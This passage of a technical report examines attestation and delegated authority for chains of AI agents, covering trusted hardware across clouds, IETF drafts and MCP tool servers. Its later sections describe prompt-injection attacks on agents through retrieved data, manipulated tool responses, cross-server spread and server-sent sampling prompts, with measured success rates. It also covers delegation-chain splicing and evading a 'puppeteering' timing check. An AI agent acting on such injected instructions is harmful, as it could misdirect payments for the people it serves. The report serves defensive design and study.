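The prototype rejected 14 of 15 other attacks. The one that succeeded was a test of the path check alone, in which Donno and colleagues added permission to approve reimbursements partway along the chain. It succeeded because the check compared the agents' names and order but did not compare their permissions. All the checks together took a median of 5.1 milliseconds and increased the message from 0.5 to 3.9 kilobytes. Those figures exclude network delays, and the prototype had no hardware attestation.

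Attesting the hospital's agent would have caught a modified program, but not an approved program that somebody had tricked into changing the amount. A better fix is for the patient's agent to sign the original authorization with a key that no other agent has.

An honest token service can still sign a misleading delegation chain. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 note to the IETF's OAuth group, describes a dishonest agent that works for Alice and submits her token together with the credential of another agent, which has only ever worked for Bob. The token service validates each separately and issues a correctly signed token that lists Bob's agent as acting for Alice.

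If Bob's agent cooperated, this is arguably just a delegation Alice didn't want. If the dishonest agent copied the credential, the log attributes the action to an agent that did nothing. The note recommends an existing OAuth field, `may_act`, that lists who may act for the user. This helps unless the attacker has compromised an agent on the list.

### Running every agent on one attested platform

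When all the agents run on one platform, as in Omega, a single attestation report can cover them all, and they don't have to verify one another over a network. The Confidential Computing Summit slides propose a similar design for payments, with the main agent, the payment agent and the tool server inside one protected boundary on Azure.

This suits a company that runs every agent itself, but not the laptop purchase, where the agents and the payment server run in three clouds. A flaw in the platform would also expose every agent. Forough and colleagues consider Omega one of the more complete designs, but find that it doesn't fully solve freshness or provenance across long delegation chains.

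Another possibility is to use separate protected areas on one machine. CAEC, a research system for Arm processors, lets these areas share memory after they attest to each other. Sharing one language model between two areas cut total memory use by 17 to 28%. AMD's confidential VMs can't share memory this way without hardware changes, because each VM encrypts its memory with a different key.

The designs differ most in whom the final service has to trust:

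| | All evidence to the final service | Check and re-sign | One platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks each agent | The final service, through its verifier | The next agent or a token service | The platform, which the final service verifies |
| What the final service learns | Every agent's measurements | As little as the current agent's name | The platform's and agents' measurements |
| Main cost | One evidence check per agent | One check and signature per hop | Every agent must move to the platform |
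| What one bad intermediary can do | Withhold evidence or misuse its own authority | Also vouch falsely for the agents before it | Send hostile text to the other agents |

### Uber's token exchange at every hop

Uber has one of the largest published deployments of check-and-re-sign, without the hardware part. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes the problem that led to it. An on-call engineer asks an agent to handle an alert. That agent calls an investigation agent, which passes the job to a monitoring agent, which proposes a code change. The code system records the monitoring agent's name but not the engineer's.

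Every program at Uber now gets a SPIFFE identity from SPIRE. Before an agent calls another agent, it uses that identity to request a token from a central service. The service checks a registry to confirm that the agent may run in this program. It then adds the agent to the list of participants and issues a token that works only at the next destination and expires after a few minutes. A gateway in front of Uber's tools can then apply rules based on both the engineer and the agents.

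Thousands of internal agents use the system. In Uber's measurements, 99% of token exchanges finish in under 40 milliseconds, and usually in under 10. A task can involve dozens of exchanges, so the total delay may still be noticeable.

Mathew and colleagues use "fully attested" to mean that the token service has signed the list of participants. They describe no TEE or hardware measurement. The Confidential Computing Summit slides are therefore correct that Uber's tokens don't prove the integrity of their issuer.

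That gap matters less inside one company, which already trusts its own token service. The service is still an obvious target, since anyone who stole its signing key could forge a delegation chain for any engineer. Keeping the key in a TEE would make it harder to steal. An outside supplier or bank would need more assurance, because it has no independent reason to trust Uber's registry.

### AURORA, which ties authority to an attested key

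A June 2026 draft combines hardware proof and delegated authority in one exchange. Khera (2026), in *Agent Unification, Runtime, and Operational Responsibility Attestation (AURORA)*, has the principal sign a Delegated Authority Token. The token contains a spending limit, a list of permitted calls, an expiry time and a hash of a public key generated inside the agent's TEE. The agent uses it like this:

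1. The agent starts a session with a service and presents the token.
2. The service returns a nonce tied to its own domain name, so the agent's answer is useless at another service.
3. The agent produces its output inside the TEE, which signs the output along with an attestation report.
4. The service checks the report and the nonce, then the token's signature and limits, and finally that the token and the report refer to the same key. It refuses the request if any check fails.

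A stolen token fails on another machine because that machine has a different key. An approved machine also fails if it has no token.

This works for one agent using one service, but it doesn't extend easily to a chain. The principal has to sign the token directly, and nobody can change it afterwards, so the main agent can't narrow it for the ordering agent. The buyer would have to sign a second token for the ordering agent's key, which may not exist until that agent starts. Khera recommends replacing the TEE's signing keys regularly for privacy, and each replacement seems to require a new signature from the buyer.

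AURORA also includes a test for "puppeteering", in which a person secretly controls an agent. The TEE records how long the agent takes to answer the nonce, and the service rejects slow answers. The test is weak because a person could write the agent's instructions before the nonce arrives. The draft mentions 15 to 50 milliseconds for a typical 4,000-token task, but a large model often needs several seconds to write an answer, so a realistic time limit would also give a person time to intervene.

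Khera acknowledges that a TEE will sign the output of an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection, and wants the attestation report to include a hash of the system prompt. The hash would reveal a change to the system prompt, but not an instruction hidden on a supplier's page that the agent reads.

In June, no production implementation existed and the prototype validator was pre-alpha. The draft is an individual submission that expires on 7 December 2026.

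### The laptop purchase, token by token

*WIMSE Workload Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, 2026), another individual draft from June, has more of the parts that the laptop purchase needs. It attaches three items to each request: an identity token, a proof that the sender holds the matching private key, and either attestation evidence or a verifier's result. All three refer to the same public key. The proof contains a unique number, which the TEE uses as the nonce for its evidence. The items travel with the request, so they can pass through a gateway that terminates the TLS connection.

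The draft covers a single caller and doesn't include delegated authority. Extending it to the laptop purchase would require at least these items:

| Item | Signer | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity token, one per agent | The agent's identity server | The agent's name and public key |
| Buyer's grant | The buyer's company | Purchase number, hash of the main agent's key, "40 laptops, approved suppliers, at most 50,000 euros", expiry, permission to delegate |
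| Main agent's grant | The main agent | Hash of the buyer's grant, hash of the ordering agent's key, the payment server's name, equal or tighter limits, expiry |
| Main agent's attestation result | A verifier | The main agent's key, a hash of its grant as the nonce, the time, the policy applied |
| Payment proof | The ordering agent | A new unique number, the payment server's address, hashes of the main agent's grant and the payment request |
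| Ordering agent's attestation result | A verifier | The ordering agent's key, the unique number as the nonce, the time, the policy applied |

A thief who copies the main agent's grant to another machine can't sign the payment proof, because the grant names the ordering agent's key. If the thief uses an attestation result from a clean copy of the ordering agent, that result contains the clean copy's key, so the comparison fails.

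An attacker who takes over the main agent might try to reuse an attestation report from before the takeover with a new grant. The old report contains the hash of the old grant, so it doesn't match the new one. The attacker would need a new report, which would reveal the takeover only if the takeover had changed something the hardware measures.

If the ordering agent works for two buyers, it might try to charge one for the other's order. But it can't attach the main agent's grant to a different buyer's authorization, because the grant contains a hash of the original authorization. It also can't raise the limit without invalidating the main agent's signature. The hash of the payment request prevents a gateway from changing the amount or the payee.

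All of this depends on the private keys staying in the TEEs. Reddy and Ritz therefore require the evidence to describe how the hardware protects the key. They also say that a service that needs attestation must refuse requests without it, since a malicious gateway could otherwise delete the evidence.

Because the caller chooses the unique number, the payment server can't rule out that the ordering agent's machine gathered the evidence earlier and saved it. A nonce from the payment server, as in AURORA, would prevent this but require another round trip. The main agent's report is even older because it dates from the delegation, so the payment server needs a maximum age for it.

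### Rules for combining the evidence

Forough and colleagues found no complete "attestation calculus" for agent chains. Such a calculus would have to cover integrity, freshness, scope, revocation and provenance together, and still be efficient to check.

The rules would be fairly simple if the final service could see everything. Let agent $i$ have measurement $m_i$, checked at time $t_i$, and let it act under grant $g_i$ with permissions $S_i$. The principal issues $g_1$, and each agent issues the next grant. At time $t$, the service would require:

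$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{integrity:}\quad & m_i \in P && \text{for every } i\\
\text{freshness:}\quad & t - t_i \le \delta && \text{for every } i\\
\text{revocation:}\quad & g_i \notin R(t) && \text{for every } i\\
\text{scope:}\quad & S_i \subseteq S_{i-1} && \text{for } i \ge 2\\
\text{provenance:}\quad & g_i \text{ contains } H(g_{i-1}) && \text{for } i \ge 2
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $P$ is the set of measurements the service accepts, $\delta$ is the maximum age of a check, $R(t)$ is the set of grants revoked by time $t$, and $H$ is a hash function. The provenance rule also assumes that the signatures are valid and that the right agents made them.

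The integrity rule is harder to check when the service sees only another party's verdict. If agent B accepted C under its own list $P_B$, the rule still holds for C provided that $P_B \subseteq P$, B checked honestly, and B was entitled to vouch for C. The service would have to establish each condition separately. Researchers have formalized parts of this problem, mostly for one rule at a time.

*Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) counts a component's integrity measurement only if the same machine has already recorded acceptable measurements of everything the component depends on. By analogy, the ordering agent's verdict on the payment server should count only if someone first measured the ordering agent's verification code. The paper's proof relies on assumptions about the measuring system that don't hold for all hardware.

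Copland, a formal language for describing attestations, can also express delegated checks. In an example from *Semantics, languages and tools for layered attestation*, a client asks a bank to measure its own system and sends the evidence to an appraiser, which signs it if it passes. The client relies on that signature instead of judging the evidence. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) uses Copland to trace where an attacker could alter evidence as it moves between components. Copland's evidence terms cover measurements, signatures and hashes, but not spending limits or revocation.

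*AGENTCAP* (November 2026), a system for authorizing agents, has rules for scope and revocation. It accepts a chain only if every grant is valid at the same moment, and it never relies on a stored record that a grant was valid earlier. This is safer than checking each grant once, when an agent issues it. But a payment server that uses downloaded revocation lists can't follow the rule exactly, because different companies' lists may date from different times.

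*AIP* (2026) also records provenance for the results that agents return along the chain. An agent adds a signed block to a Biscuit token to describe its result. By default the agent reports on its own work, but the delegating agent or an outside party can check the result and add a signature. A self-reported block proves who made the claim, but the buyer still has to decide whether to believe it.

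Revocation is harder when agents have already started work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) includes a proof about confirming that revoked authority is no longer in use. Each service installs a barrier that rejects new actions under that authority, and its log must account for every action it accepted earlier. A verifier issues a certificate only after it has matching evidence from every service on a fixed list. In the laptop purchase, that list would have to include every supplier and payment provider the agents had contacted, even those the ordering agent found on its own.

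## Verifying an agent that runs in another cloud or organization

To apply the integrity rule, the payment server has to know which measurements to accept from each agent in the chain. In the laptop purchase, those measurements come from three clouds in different formats, and some of the software they cover belongs to the cloud providers. The server must also decide whether a key really belongs to the buyer's company.

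### Four kinds of signed evidence

Suppose the main agent's VM in Azure runs on an AMD processor and the price-comparison agent in Google Cloud runs on an Intel one. The payment server runs in an AWS Nitro enclave, an isolated environment designed by Amazon. If one of the agents runs its language model locally, an NVIDIA graphics processor produces a separate attestation report.

| Evidence | What it measures | Room for a nonce or key | Signer | Root key |
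|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP report | One hash of the VM's memory at launch, with firmware versions and the chip's identifier | 64 bytes | The chip's security processor | AMD's |
| Intel TDX quote | A hash of the VM's memory at launch, four registers that software can extend later, and a hash of Intel's TDX module | 64 bytes | An Intel program in an SGX enclave on the same machine | Intel's |
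| AWS Nitro document | Separate hashes of the enclave's image, kernel and application, and of the AWS role of its parent machine | Separate fields for a nonce, a public key and other data | Amazon's Nitro system | Amazon's |
| NVIDIA GPU report | The GPU's firmware and configuration | 32 bytes | The GPU | NVIDIA's |

A verifier can't treat these hashes as interchangeable. AMD's hash is fixed at launch, so anything that loads later needs a separate record, usually in a virtual TPM. AMD's hash also normally covers the starting state of each virtual processor, so the same image can produce different hashes on VMs with four and eight processors.

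Platforms report even a simple fact, such as whether debugging is on, in different ways. A verifier has to confirm that debugging is off, because a debugger would let the host read a protected VM's memory. An AMD report records this as one bit in the VM's policy, and an Intel quote records it as one bit in the VM's attributes. A Nitro enclave in debug mode reports zeros in place of its image hashes.

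The GPU's report describes the GPU but not the weights in its memory. It must also be tied to the processor's report, or an attacker could combine a fresh processor report from one machine with an old GPU report from another. Spina and colleagues require the machine to derive the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's challenge and a hash of the TLS key. The verifier recomputes the nonce and checks it against the GPU's report. A server with eight GPUs needs eight reports, and the whole machine fails verification if any of them fails.

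The shared nonce shows that both chips answered the same challenge, but they could still be in different servers. To rule that out, the verifier presumably has to rely on the measured software in the VM, which sets up the encrypted channel to the GPU.

### The provider's firmware beneath the customer's VM

TDX machines in Azure and Google Cloud both produce quotes that lead back to Intel's root key, and one program can check both signatures, so the Confidential Computing Summit slides go too far in reporting no chain of trust between them. The measurements in the quotes are harder to check, because each provider puts its own firmware beneath the customer's software.

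In an Azure confidential VM, Microsoft's layer is the paravisor, which runs inside the protected VM at a higher privilege level than the customer's operating system and provides the virtual TPM. On AMD hardware, the chip's report attests to the paravisor, and the virtual TPM then attests to the customer's kernel and everything loaded after it. A malicious paravisor could read the main agent's memory and report false measurements for the agent's software. Microsoft published the source code of a newer paravisor, OpenHCL, in 2024, but outsiders still have to establish that the hash in a given report came from that code.

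Google signs statements listing the measurements to expect from its VM firmware. The signature shows that Google endorses the firmware, but not what the firmware does. AWS publishes the source of the firmware for its SEV-SNP machines, so customers can build it and calculate the hash themselves. That is stronger evidence, but it doesn't help with Nitro enclaves, because Amazon's hypervisor isolates them and the Nitro attestation document contains no hash of the hypervisor.

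In MITRE's framework, Spina and colleagues let the platform vendor set the reference hashes for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software, and forbid customers to override them. This stops a rogue employee at the customer from approving a tampered kernel, but it offers no protection if the vendor itself approves bad firmware.

### Verification services and key release

Many customers leave the checking to a service. They usually want it for key release, in which a cloud gives a decryption key only to an approved program.

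Microsoft Azure Attestation checks the evidence and returns a signed token, and Azure's key vault releases a key if the token meets the customer's policy. Google's Confidential Space runs a container on a locked-down operating system that Google builds. Its verification service issues a token that includes the container's hash, and other Google services accept the token as a login. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) checks a Nitro enclave's attestation document directly instead of relying on a token. If the hashes in the document meet the conditions in the key's policy, KMS encrypts its reply with the public key from the document, so only that enclave can read it.

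Intel Trust Authority verifies machines in more than one cloud. A customer who uses it no longer depends on the cloud provider's verdict but does depend on Intel as both the chip's maker and the service's operator.

Administrators can already connect clouds in pairs. AWS, for example, accepts logins from outside token issuers, so an administrator could configure it to accept Google's tokens. AWS would then rely on Google's verdict without seeing the evidence.

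### One purchase, from Azure to Google Cloud to AWS

In the laptop purchase, the agents and the payment server have to take a provider's word at almost every step:

1. The main agent's VM starts in Azure. The paravisor loads first and its virtual TPM records the agent's software. Anyone who relies on that record takes Microsoft's word that the paravisor is sound.
2. Azure Attestation checks the record and issues a token. A party that accepts the token also takes Microsoft's word for the check.
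3. The main agent asks the price-comparison agent for prices and receives a Confidential Space token. It takes Google's word for the operating system, the firmware and the check. The expected hash of the container comes from the company that wrote the price-comparison agent.
4. Before ordering, the main agent asks the payment server for a Nitro document. It takes Amazon's word for everything beneath the enclave's image.
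5. The main agent sends the order with its Azure token. The payment server needs its own code to check Microsoft's signature, because the attestation conditions in KMS apply to Amazon's documents.
6. The payment server requests its payment key from KMS. The payment company takes Amazon's word that KMS enforces the conditions.

Some of this trust is avoidable. The payment server could require the AMD report and the virtual TPM's record instead of the Azure token. It would then no longer have to trust Microsoft's verdict in step 2, but it would still have to trust the paravisor in step 1. The payment company could move from Nitro to a SEV-SNP machine in AWS. AMD would then sign the evidence, although Amazon would still supply the firmware and control physical access to the data center.

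### Whose signature a relying party accepts

Spina and colleagues sort evidence by whom the relying party must trust between the chip and itself. They define three types of trust anchor and want every machine to disclose which type applies to each piece of evidence:

| Type | Who stands between the chip and the relying party | Example in the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A, silicon-rooted | Nobody; the certificates lead straight to the chip maker's root key | The main agent's AMD report |
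| B, provider-mediated | The cloud provider, through a credential or a verification service | The Azure and Confidential Space tokens |
| C, vendor-service-mediated | A verification service run by the chip maker | A result from NVIDIA's or Intel's service |

One machine can mix types, with Type A for its processor and Type C for its GPU. The Nitro document doesn't fit the scheme neatly because Amazon both made the hardware, which suggests Type A, and runs the cloud, which suggests Type B. A relying party that worries about the provider should treat the document as Type B.

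Each relying party then declares a "provider trust stance". A provider-inclusive party accepts all three types, and a provider-independent one accepts only Type A. A provider-limited party chooses which types to accept, for example Type B but not Type C. In the framework, a company renting infrastructure is inclusive by default, the operator of an application is limited, and an end user is independent, because the end user didn't choose the cloud.

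These defaults would complicate the laptop purchase. The buyer didn't choose AWS and is effectively an end user of the payment server. By default, the main agent would reject the Confidential Space token, and would also reject the Nitro document if it counts as Type B. The buyer would have to relax the defaults or find suppliers that offer a chip maker's evidence directly.

Even under a strict stance, "provider-independent" evidence can depend on the provider for its reference values. The stance excludes the provider from the chain of signatures, but the AMD report from Azure still measures Microsoft's paravisor, and the expected hash comes from Microsoft. The framework would be clearer if it required machines to disclose the source of these values along with the type of signature.

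The Confidential Computing Summit slides report that Apple has moved part of its private AI service onto Google Cloud. This large deployment combines Intel TDX, NVIDIA's protected GPUs and Google's own Titan security chip as trust anchors. Like Nitro, Titan is a hard case because its maker also runs the cloud.

The framework also shows outsiders less of the evidence. The application's operator sees container hashes, software inventories and runtime events, whereas an end user gets proof of the hardware and a summary of the machine's status. That protects the operator's privacy, but a payment server that receives only the summary can't apply its own list of accepted software. The draft is also inconsistent about who decides the verdict on a machine. Spina and colleagues call the verdict "singular and authoritative", but a page later they expect the same evidence to produce different verdicts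 for parties with different stances. Companies that don't share a policy need to be able to reach different verdicts.

### What a common format would save

Without a common format, each cloud's customers need a way to interpret the results of every other cloud. For $n$ clouds, the number of one-way mappings is:

$$M_{\text{pairs}} = n(n-1), \qquad M_{\text{common}} = n$$

Without a common format, each cloud's results need a separate mapping to every other cloud's format, such as Azure to Google Cloud and Google Cloud to Azure. Three clouds need six mappings, and six clouds need thirty. With a common format, each cloud needs only one mapping for its own results, so six clouds need six.

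The saving is larger for verification results, which each cloud expresses differently. It is smaller for raw evidence because the clouds buy many of their chips from the same makers. A verifier that can read AMD, Intel, Amazon and NVIDIA evidence covers much of the market, regardless of how many clouds there are.

The IETF's RATS group has developed most of what this verification requires. EAT Attestation Results, a draft, uses the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) to carry the verifier's findings, its identity and the policy it applied. A companion draft, usually called AR4SI, defines what the findings cover, such as the hardware, the configuration and the programs that loaded, and the possible grades for each: affirming, warning, contraindicated, or no finding. A payment server could then require "affirming" for hardware and programs without knowing how AMD or Intel encodes either.

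The grade depends on the verifier's policy. One verifier may grade an old firmware version as a warning while another affirms it. The payment server therefore needs the policy as well as the grade, or it is again accepting someone else's standards.

The same field name can also refer to different facts. Google's Confidential Space tokens use EAT's debugging field, `dbgstat`, to indicate whether the machine runs the production image or a debug image that lets an operator log in. The debug bit in an AMD report indicates whether the host can debug the VM from outside. If a converter copied AMD's bit into `dbgstat`, the token would be valid, but a relying party could wrongly conclude that nobody could log in.

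A verifier also needs the expected measurements in a form it can read. RATS is developing CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a signed file in which a supplier lists reference values for its hardware, firmware or software. Microsoft could publish one for each paravisor version, and the price-comparison agent's developer could publish one for each container. The payment company's verifier would fetch both instead of asking each supplier for hashes by email. CoRIM shows who vouches for a reference value but doesn't make the value more reliable, since a supplier can sign a valid manifest containing the hash of a flawed build.

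### Independent verifiers, federation and CrossGuard

The payment company could run its own verifier, for example with the open-source project Veraison, so that it doesn't rely on any cloud provider's verdict. The verifier would collect the AMD report, the TDX quote and the manifests, apply a single policy, and issue results in the common format. However, the company would have to update the verifier for every new firmware version, and a late update could block honest customers. Several companies could share a verifier to spread that work, but anyone who compromised it could approve false evidence for all of them.

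Two organizations with SPIFFE identity servers can federate by exchanging the public keys that those servers use for signing. The payment server can then check the name "purchasing/main-agent" without contacting the buyer's company. The name includes no measurement, so the payment server has to trust that the buyer's company checked the machine before issuing the name. *AI Identity* rates SPIFFE and WIMSE as the most mature option for authentication, but limited to identity, with no authorization.

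Commercial products don't yet solve this problem. The same survey found that vendors that issue, verify and govern agent identities use incompatible credential formats, trust roots and delegation rules. A payment company that bought one of these products would still need a converter for customers who had bought another.

CrossGuard, the research design in which TDX and SEV-SNP machines attest to each other, needs no infrastructure that both sides trust. In a direct exchange between an AMD and an Intel machine, each has to verify the other's evidence itself. AMD and Intel don't have to cooperate, but both VMs need code for both attestation formats, and a payment server on Nitro would add a third. Each VM also needs reference values for software it doesn't run, including the other provider's firmware. Direct attestation would therefore suit two services that work together for months better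 than an agent that contacts a new supplier every few minutes.

### First contact between organizations

Suppose all of that works, and the payment server receives valid evidence that a company it has never dealt with is running approved purchasing software on genuine hardware. An impostor could produce the same evidence by renting a confidential VM and installing the same software, then register a web address one letter away from the real buyer's. The attestation would still be accurate, because the impostor's machine does run that software on genuine hardware.

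Under R2, the second of Reece's ten requirements for delegation between organizations, a relying party must be able to verify authority from another organization without an earlier agreement about that particular interaction. Systems that assume a shared identity provider or a federation set up in advance don't meet this requirement in general. SPIFFE federation, as companies normally configure it, doesn't meet it for this reason.

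The draft divides the problem into acquisition and binding. Acquisition is how the payment server obtains a key for an unknown organization, and technology can solve it completely. The buyer's company could publish its keys at a standard address on its website or in a public directory that both companies had joined for their own reasons. Binding is establishing that the key belongs to the company it names. Reece argues that some initial act has to tie the key to the real organization, however the key is obtained.

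The argument is sound, because any proof of the link depends on another party's statement. Each additional statement makes fraud harder but adds another party to trust. For example, a certificate authority might confirm that the buyer's company controls its web address, but the payment server then has to trust the authority and still establish that the address belongs to the company, not to an impostor whose address differs by one letter. A business register could confirm this, but the payment server then has to trust the register and determine which register is the right one.

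The hash of an AWS role in a Nitro attestation document can show which AWS customer account runs an enclave, if the relying party already knows which role to expect. The relying party must still trust someone's claim that the account belongs to the company it is dealing with.

R2 therefore requires a full solution for acquisition but only a limit on the risk in binding. Reece suggests two ways to limit that risk, and one is for the relying party to require stronger evidence when more is at stake. The payment server might answer a question about fees after checking only a web certificate, but ask for a signed contract and a verified bank account before it accepts an order for 49,960 euros.

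It can also avoid repeating the first check. Once the payment company has established that key $k_0$ belongs to the buyer's company, each key can sign its successor, and a chain of hashes can preserve the order:

$$h_0 = H(k_0), \qquad h_{i+1} = H(h_i \,\|\, k_{i+1}), \qquad k_i \text{ signs } h_{i+1}$$

Here $\|$ joins two values. The payment server stores $k_0$ once and can follow the chain to the current key, so the hundredth purchase requires no more trust than the second. This is the continuity Reece means, although the draft does not prescribe a specific construction.

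Continuity also preserves mistakes. If the payment company accepted an impostor's key at the start, every later signature would seem to confirm that the impostor was the real company. A thief who stole the real company's current key could sign a successor and lock the company out. If the real company lost its key, it would have to make first contact again, which an attacker could imitate. The stored keys are also a valuable target, and Reece requires that nobody be able to replace them unnoticed.

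Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning which person granted it. Permanent identifiers would let services combine a person's activities across unrelated sites. For the laptops, the payment server needs to know that the company will pay, but it has no obvious need for the name of the employee who asked.

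### Where the standards stood in late 2026

At its July 2026 meeting in Vienna, the IETF considered forming a group on protocols for communication between agents, called agentproto. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft record of the session, gives these results from a non-binding show of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
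| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Many people evidently wanted a group but disliked its proposed scope. The vote on scope may overstate the opposition, because Laurent Ciavaglia, who presented the proposal and was one of the note-takers, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete". It is harder to discount the gap between the 137 people willing to write or review drafts and the 42 willing to implement them.

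Several participants raised the problems of the laptop purchase. Brian Carpenter noted that crossing trust boundaries makes everything harder. Stephen Farrell worried that the authorization information passed between agents is very complicated and that nobody has shown it can be handled safely. Farrell suggested waiting for a proof of concept. Naveed Ihsanullah observed that sessions end and credentials expire, and asked whether anyone would define a lasting owner responsible for an agent. The first act of binding has to identify that owner.

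The group as proposed would not have solved cross-cloud attestation. Slides for the IETF session leave agent identity to WIMSE, authorization to the OAuth group, and discovery to a proposed group called DAWN. The slides' list of related venues doesn't include RATS, the group that works on attestation formats.

After the vote, the responsible area director, Charles Eckel, confirmed that agentproto would get a new mailing list, where the chairs were to reopen the charter's scope. DAWN had a similar problem. According to IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), Roman Danyliw blocked its draft charter on 31 August. The charter limited discovery to agents "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations", and Danyliw asked what that wording was meant to limit.

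The OAuth and WIMSE groups continued their work on agent identity at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, where they held a joint session on whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or one running copy of it. The distinction matters for attestation because a measurement describes software that thousands of machines may share, while a key can belong to one machine.

WIMSE has also adopted AIMS, a draft architecture that combines existing standards for agent identity. In April, *AI Identity* described AIMS as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide to the competing proposals, notes that AIMS had become a working group draft by early December. Two of the other proposals are unrelated designs, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version has become an input to work at the OpenID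 Foundation, while the one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth.

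## Attesting tool servers and tool calls

Most of this standards work would help a service recognize the agent that calls it, but the agent has just as little information about the service. Before the main agent sends a payment of 49,960 euros, it should check what code will handle the payment. Afterwards, it should check whether the response can be trusted.

### One tool call, from request to result

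Suppose the main agent pays a supplier through a tool named `create_payment`. With MCP as it stood in December 2026, the call goes like this:

1. The agent's MCP client opens a TLS connection, which authenticates the payment server's hostname, and requests the list of tools. The client has only the server's word for the tools' descriptions and for the server's own name and version.
2. The model chooses `create_payment` and fills in the payee and the amount. Nothing authenticates this choice, and hostile text that the model read earlier may have influenced it.
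3. The client sends the call with an OAuth token, which shows the buyer's authority. If a gateway ends the TLS connection, it can change the payee or the amount before passing the call on.
4. The payment server runs its function and instructs a bank. MCP does not cover which code runs or what the bank does.
5. The result returns over TLS. The server should name itself in the result, but that name is also only its own claim.
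6. The client adds the result to the text that the model reads next, alongside results from other servers.

For step 3, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires HTTP headers to repeat the method and the tool's name, so a gateway can route or filter calls without reading the message body. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and `create_payment` in the body, so the server must compare the two and reject the call if they differ.

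### Three weaknesses in MCP's design

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, examined MCP's original specification and found three weaknesses that better-written servers would not fix.

A server declares its own capabilities, such as offering tools or data, and nobody checks the declaration, so a server that declared that it offers only data could later use other features.

Servers could also send prompts labeled as the user's. The specification allowed this through sampling, a feature that lets a server send the agent's model a prompt to complete. Maloyan and Namiot examined three applications, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and none gave users a way to notice that such a prompt came from the server.

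Finally, the model reads the output of all connected servers together, with no record of which server returned which text. A supplier's catalog server could return a line that leads the model to call the payment server.

To measure the effect, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on three models. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from existing benchmarks and wrote the rest. They compared agents that used tools through MCP with agents that called the same tools directly, and then repeated the MCP tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension. The percentages show how often the attacks succeeded:

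| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarize the increase in attack success from MCP as 23 to 41%, but these are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase, 16.6 points for instructions in retrieved data. They tested old models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the differences between columns are more informative than the success rates. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 17 attack types, also suggests weaknesses in the specification, because attacks on the protocol itself succeeded every time on all three platforms tested.

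In the AttestMCP extension, platform vendors run certificate authorities that sign a list of each server's capabilities. Every message carries an HMAC, a timestamp and a nonce. The client labels sampling requests with the server they came from, and the user must approve any flow of data from one server to another. AttestMCP adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client has cached the certificate.

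This is the certificate kind of attestation, since it involves no hardware measurement. Much of the benefit probably comes from separating the servers. In a separate test, blocking all flows between servers cut the success rate of cross-server attacks to 8.7%, the same figure as in the table, but agents then completed only 61.8% of their tasks instead of 94.2%. With AttestMCP's default setting, which asks the user instead, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. Maloyan and Namiot do not explain why the table's figure for the default setting matches the stricter setting's result, so the 8.7% may come with a large loss of usefulness. They also assume that users read every approval request carefully.

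Most of the attacks that still succeeded used hostile text that a properly certified server had retrieved. The catalog server's certificate does not cover the text suppliers write in the catalog.

### What MCP has changed since

The July 2026 release partly addressed the sampling problem. It deprecated sampling and stopped servers from sending their own requests. A server that needs more information now responds to the client's call with a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer, so the client knows which call prompted the question. But sampling will keep working for at least a year, and the release has no rule for labeling a server's text when the model reads it.

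The other two weaknesses remain. Servers describe themselves, and the protocol sets no boundary between them. The complete list of changes includes no attestation of servers or calls.

The release also made MCP stateless, so any copy of a server can handle any request. Large services are then easier to run but harder to attest, because the copy that the agent checked at 14:00 may not be the one that receives its payment at 14:01. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, therefore argues that the evidence should accompany each call.

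No newer specification existed in early December. The roadmap, updated on 16 November, schedules the next one for 30 March 2027 instead of December (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The planned security work concerns agent identity, not server identity. The only attestation under discussion is "human-presence attestation", which would distinguish a person at a screen from an agent running alone.

Model Context Protocol's six-month release schedule, announced in November, requires proposals for the March release to be complete by mid-January. Server attestation is therefore unlikely to enter the core specification before September 2027. It could arrive sooner as an optional extension, since the July release created a formal framework for extensions. Server cards, which are still in development, are descriptions that a client can read at a fixed web address before it connects. A card could point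 to a server's attestation evidence.

### Refusing servers that nobody has vouched for

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) built such a check without changing MCP's messages. The work began when Metere wanted to let an agent use Google's Gmail server without giving it any tool that could delete the whole mailbox.

A server's operator publishes a signed clearance at a fixed web address. The clearance identifies the server, gives the most sensitive class of data it may handle, and can list the hostnames where it applies. Before the first call, the agent's software checks that it accepts the signer, that this signer may approve that class of data, that the signature is valid, and that the hostname matches.

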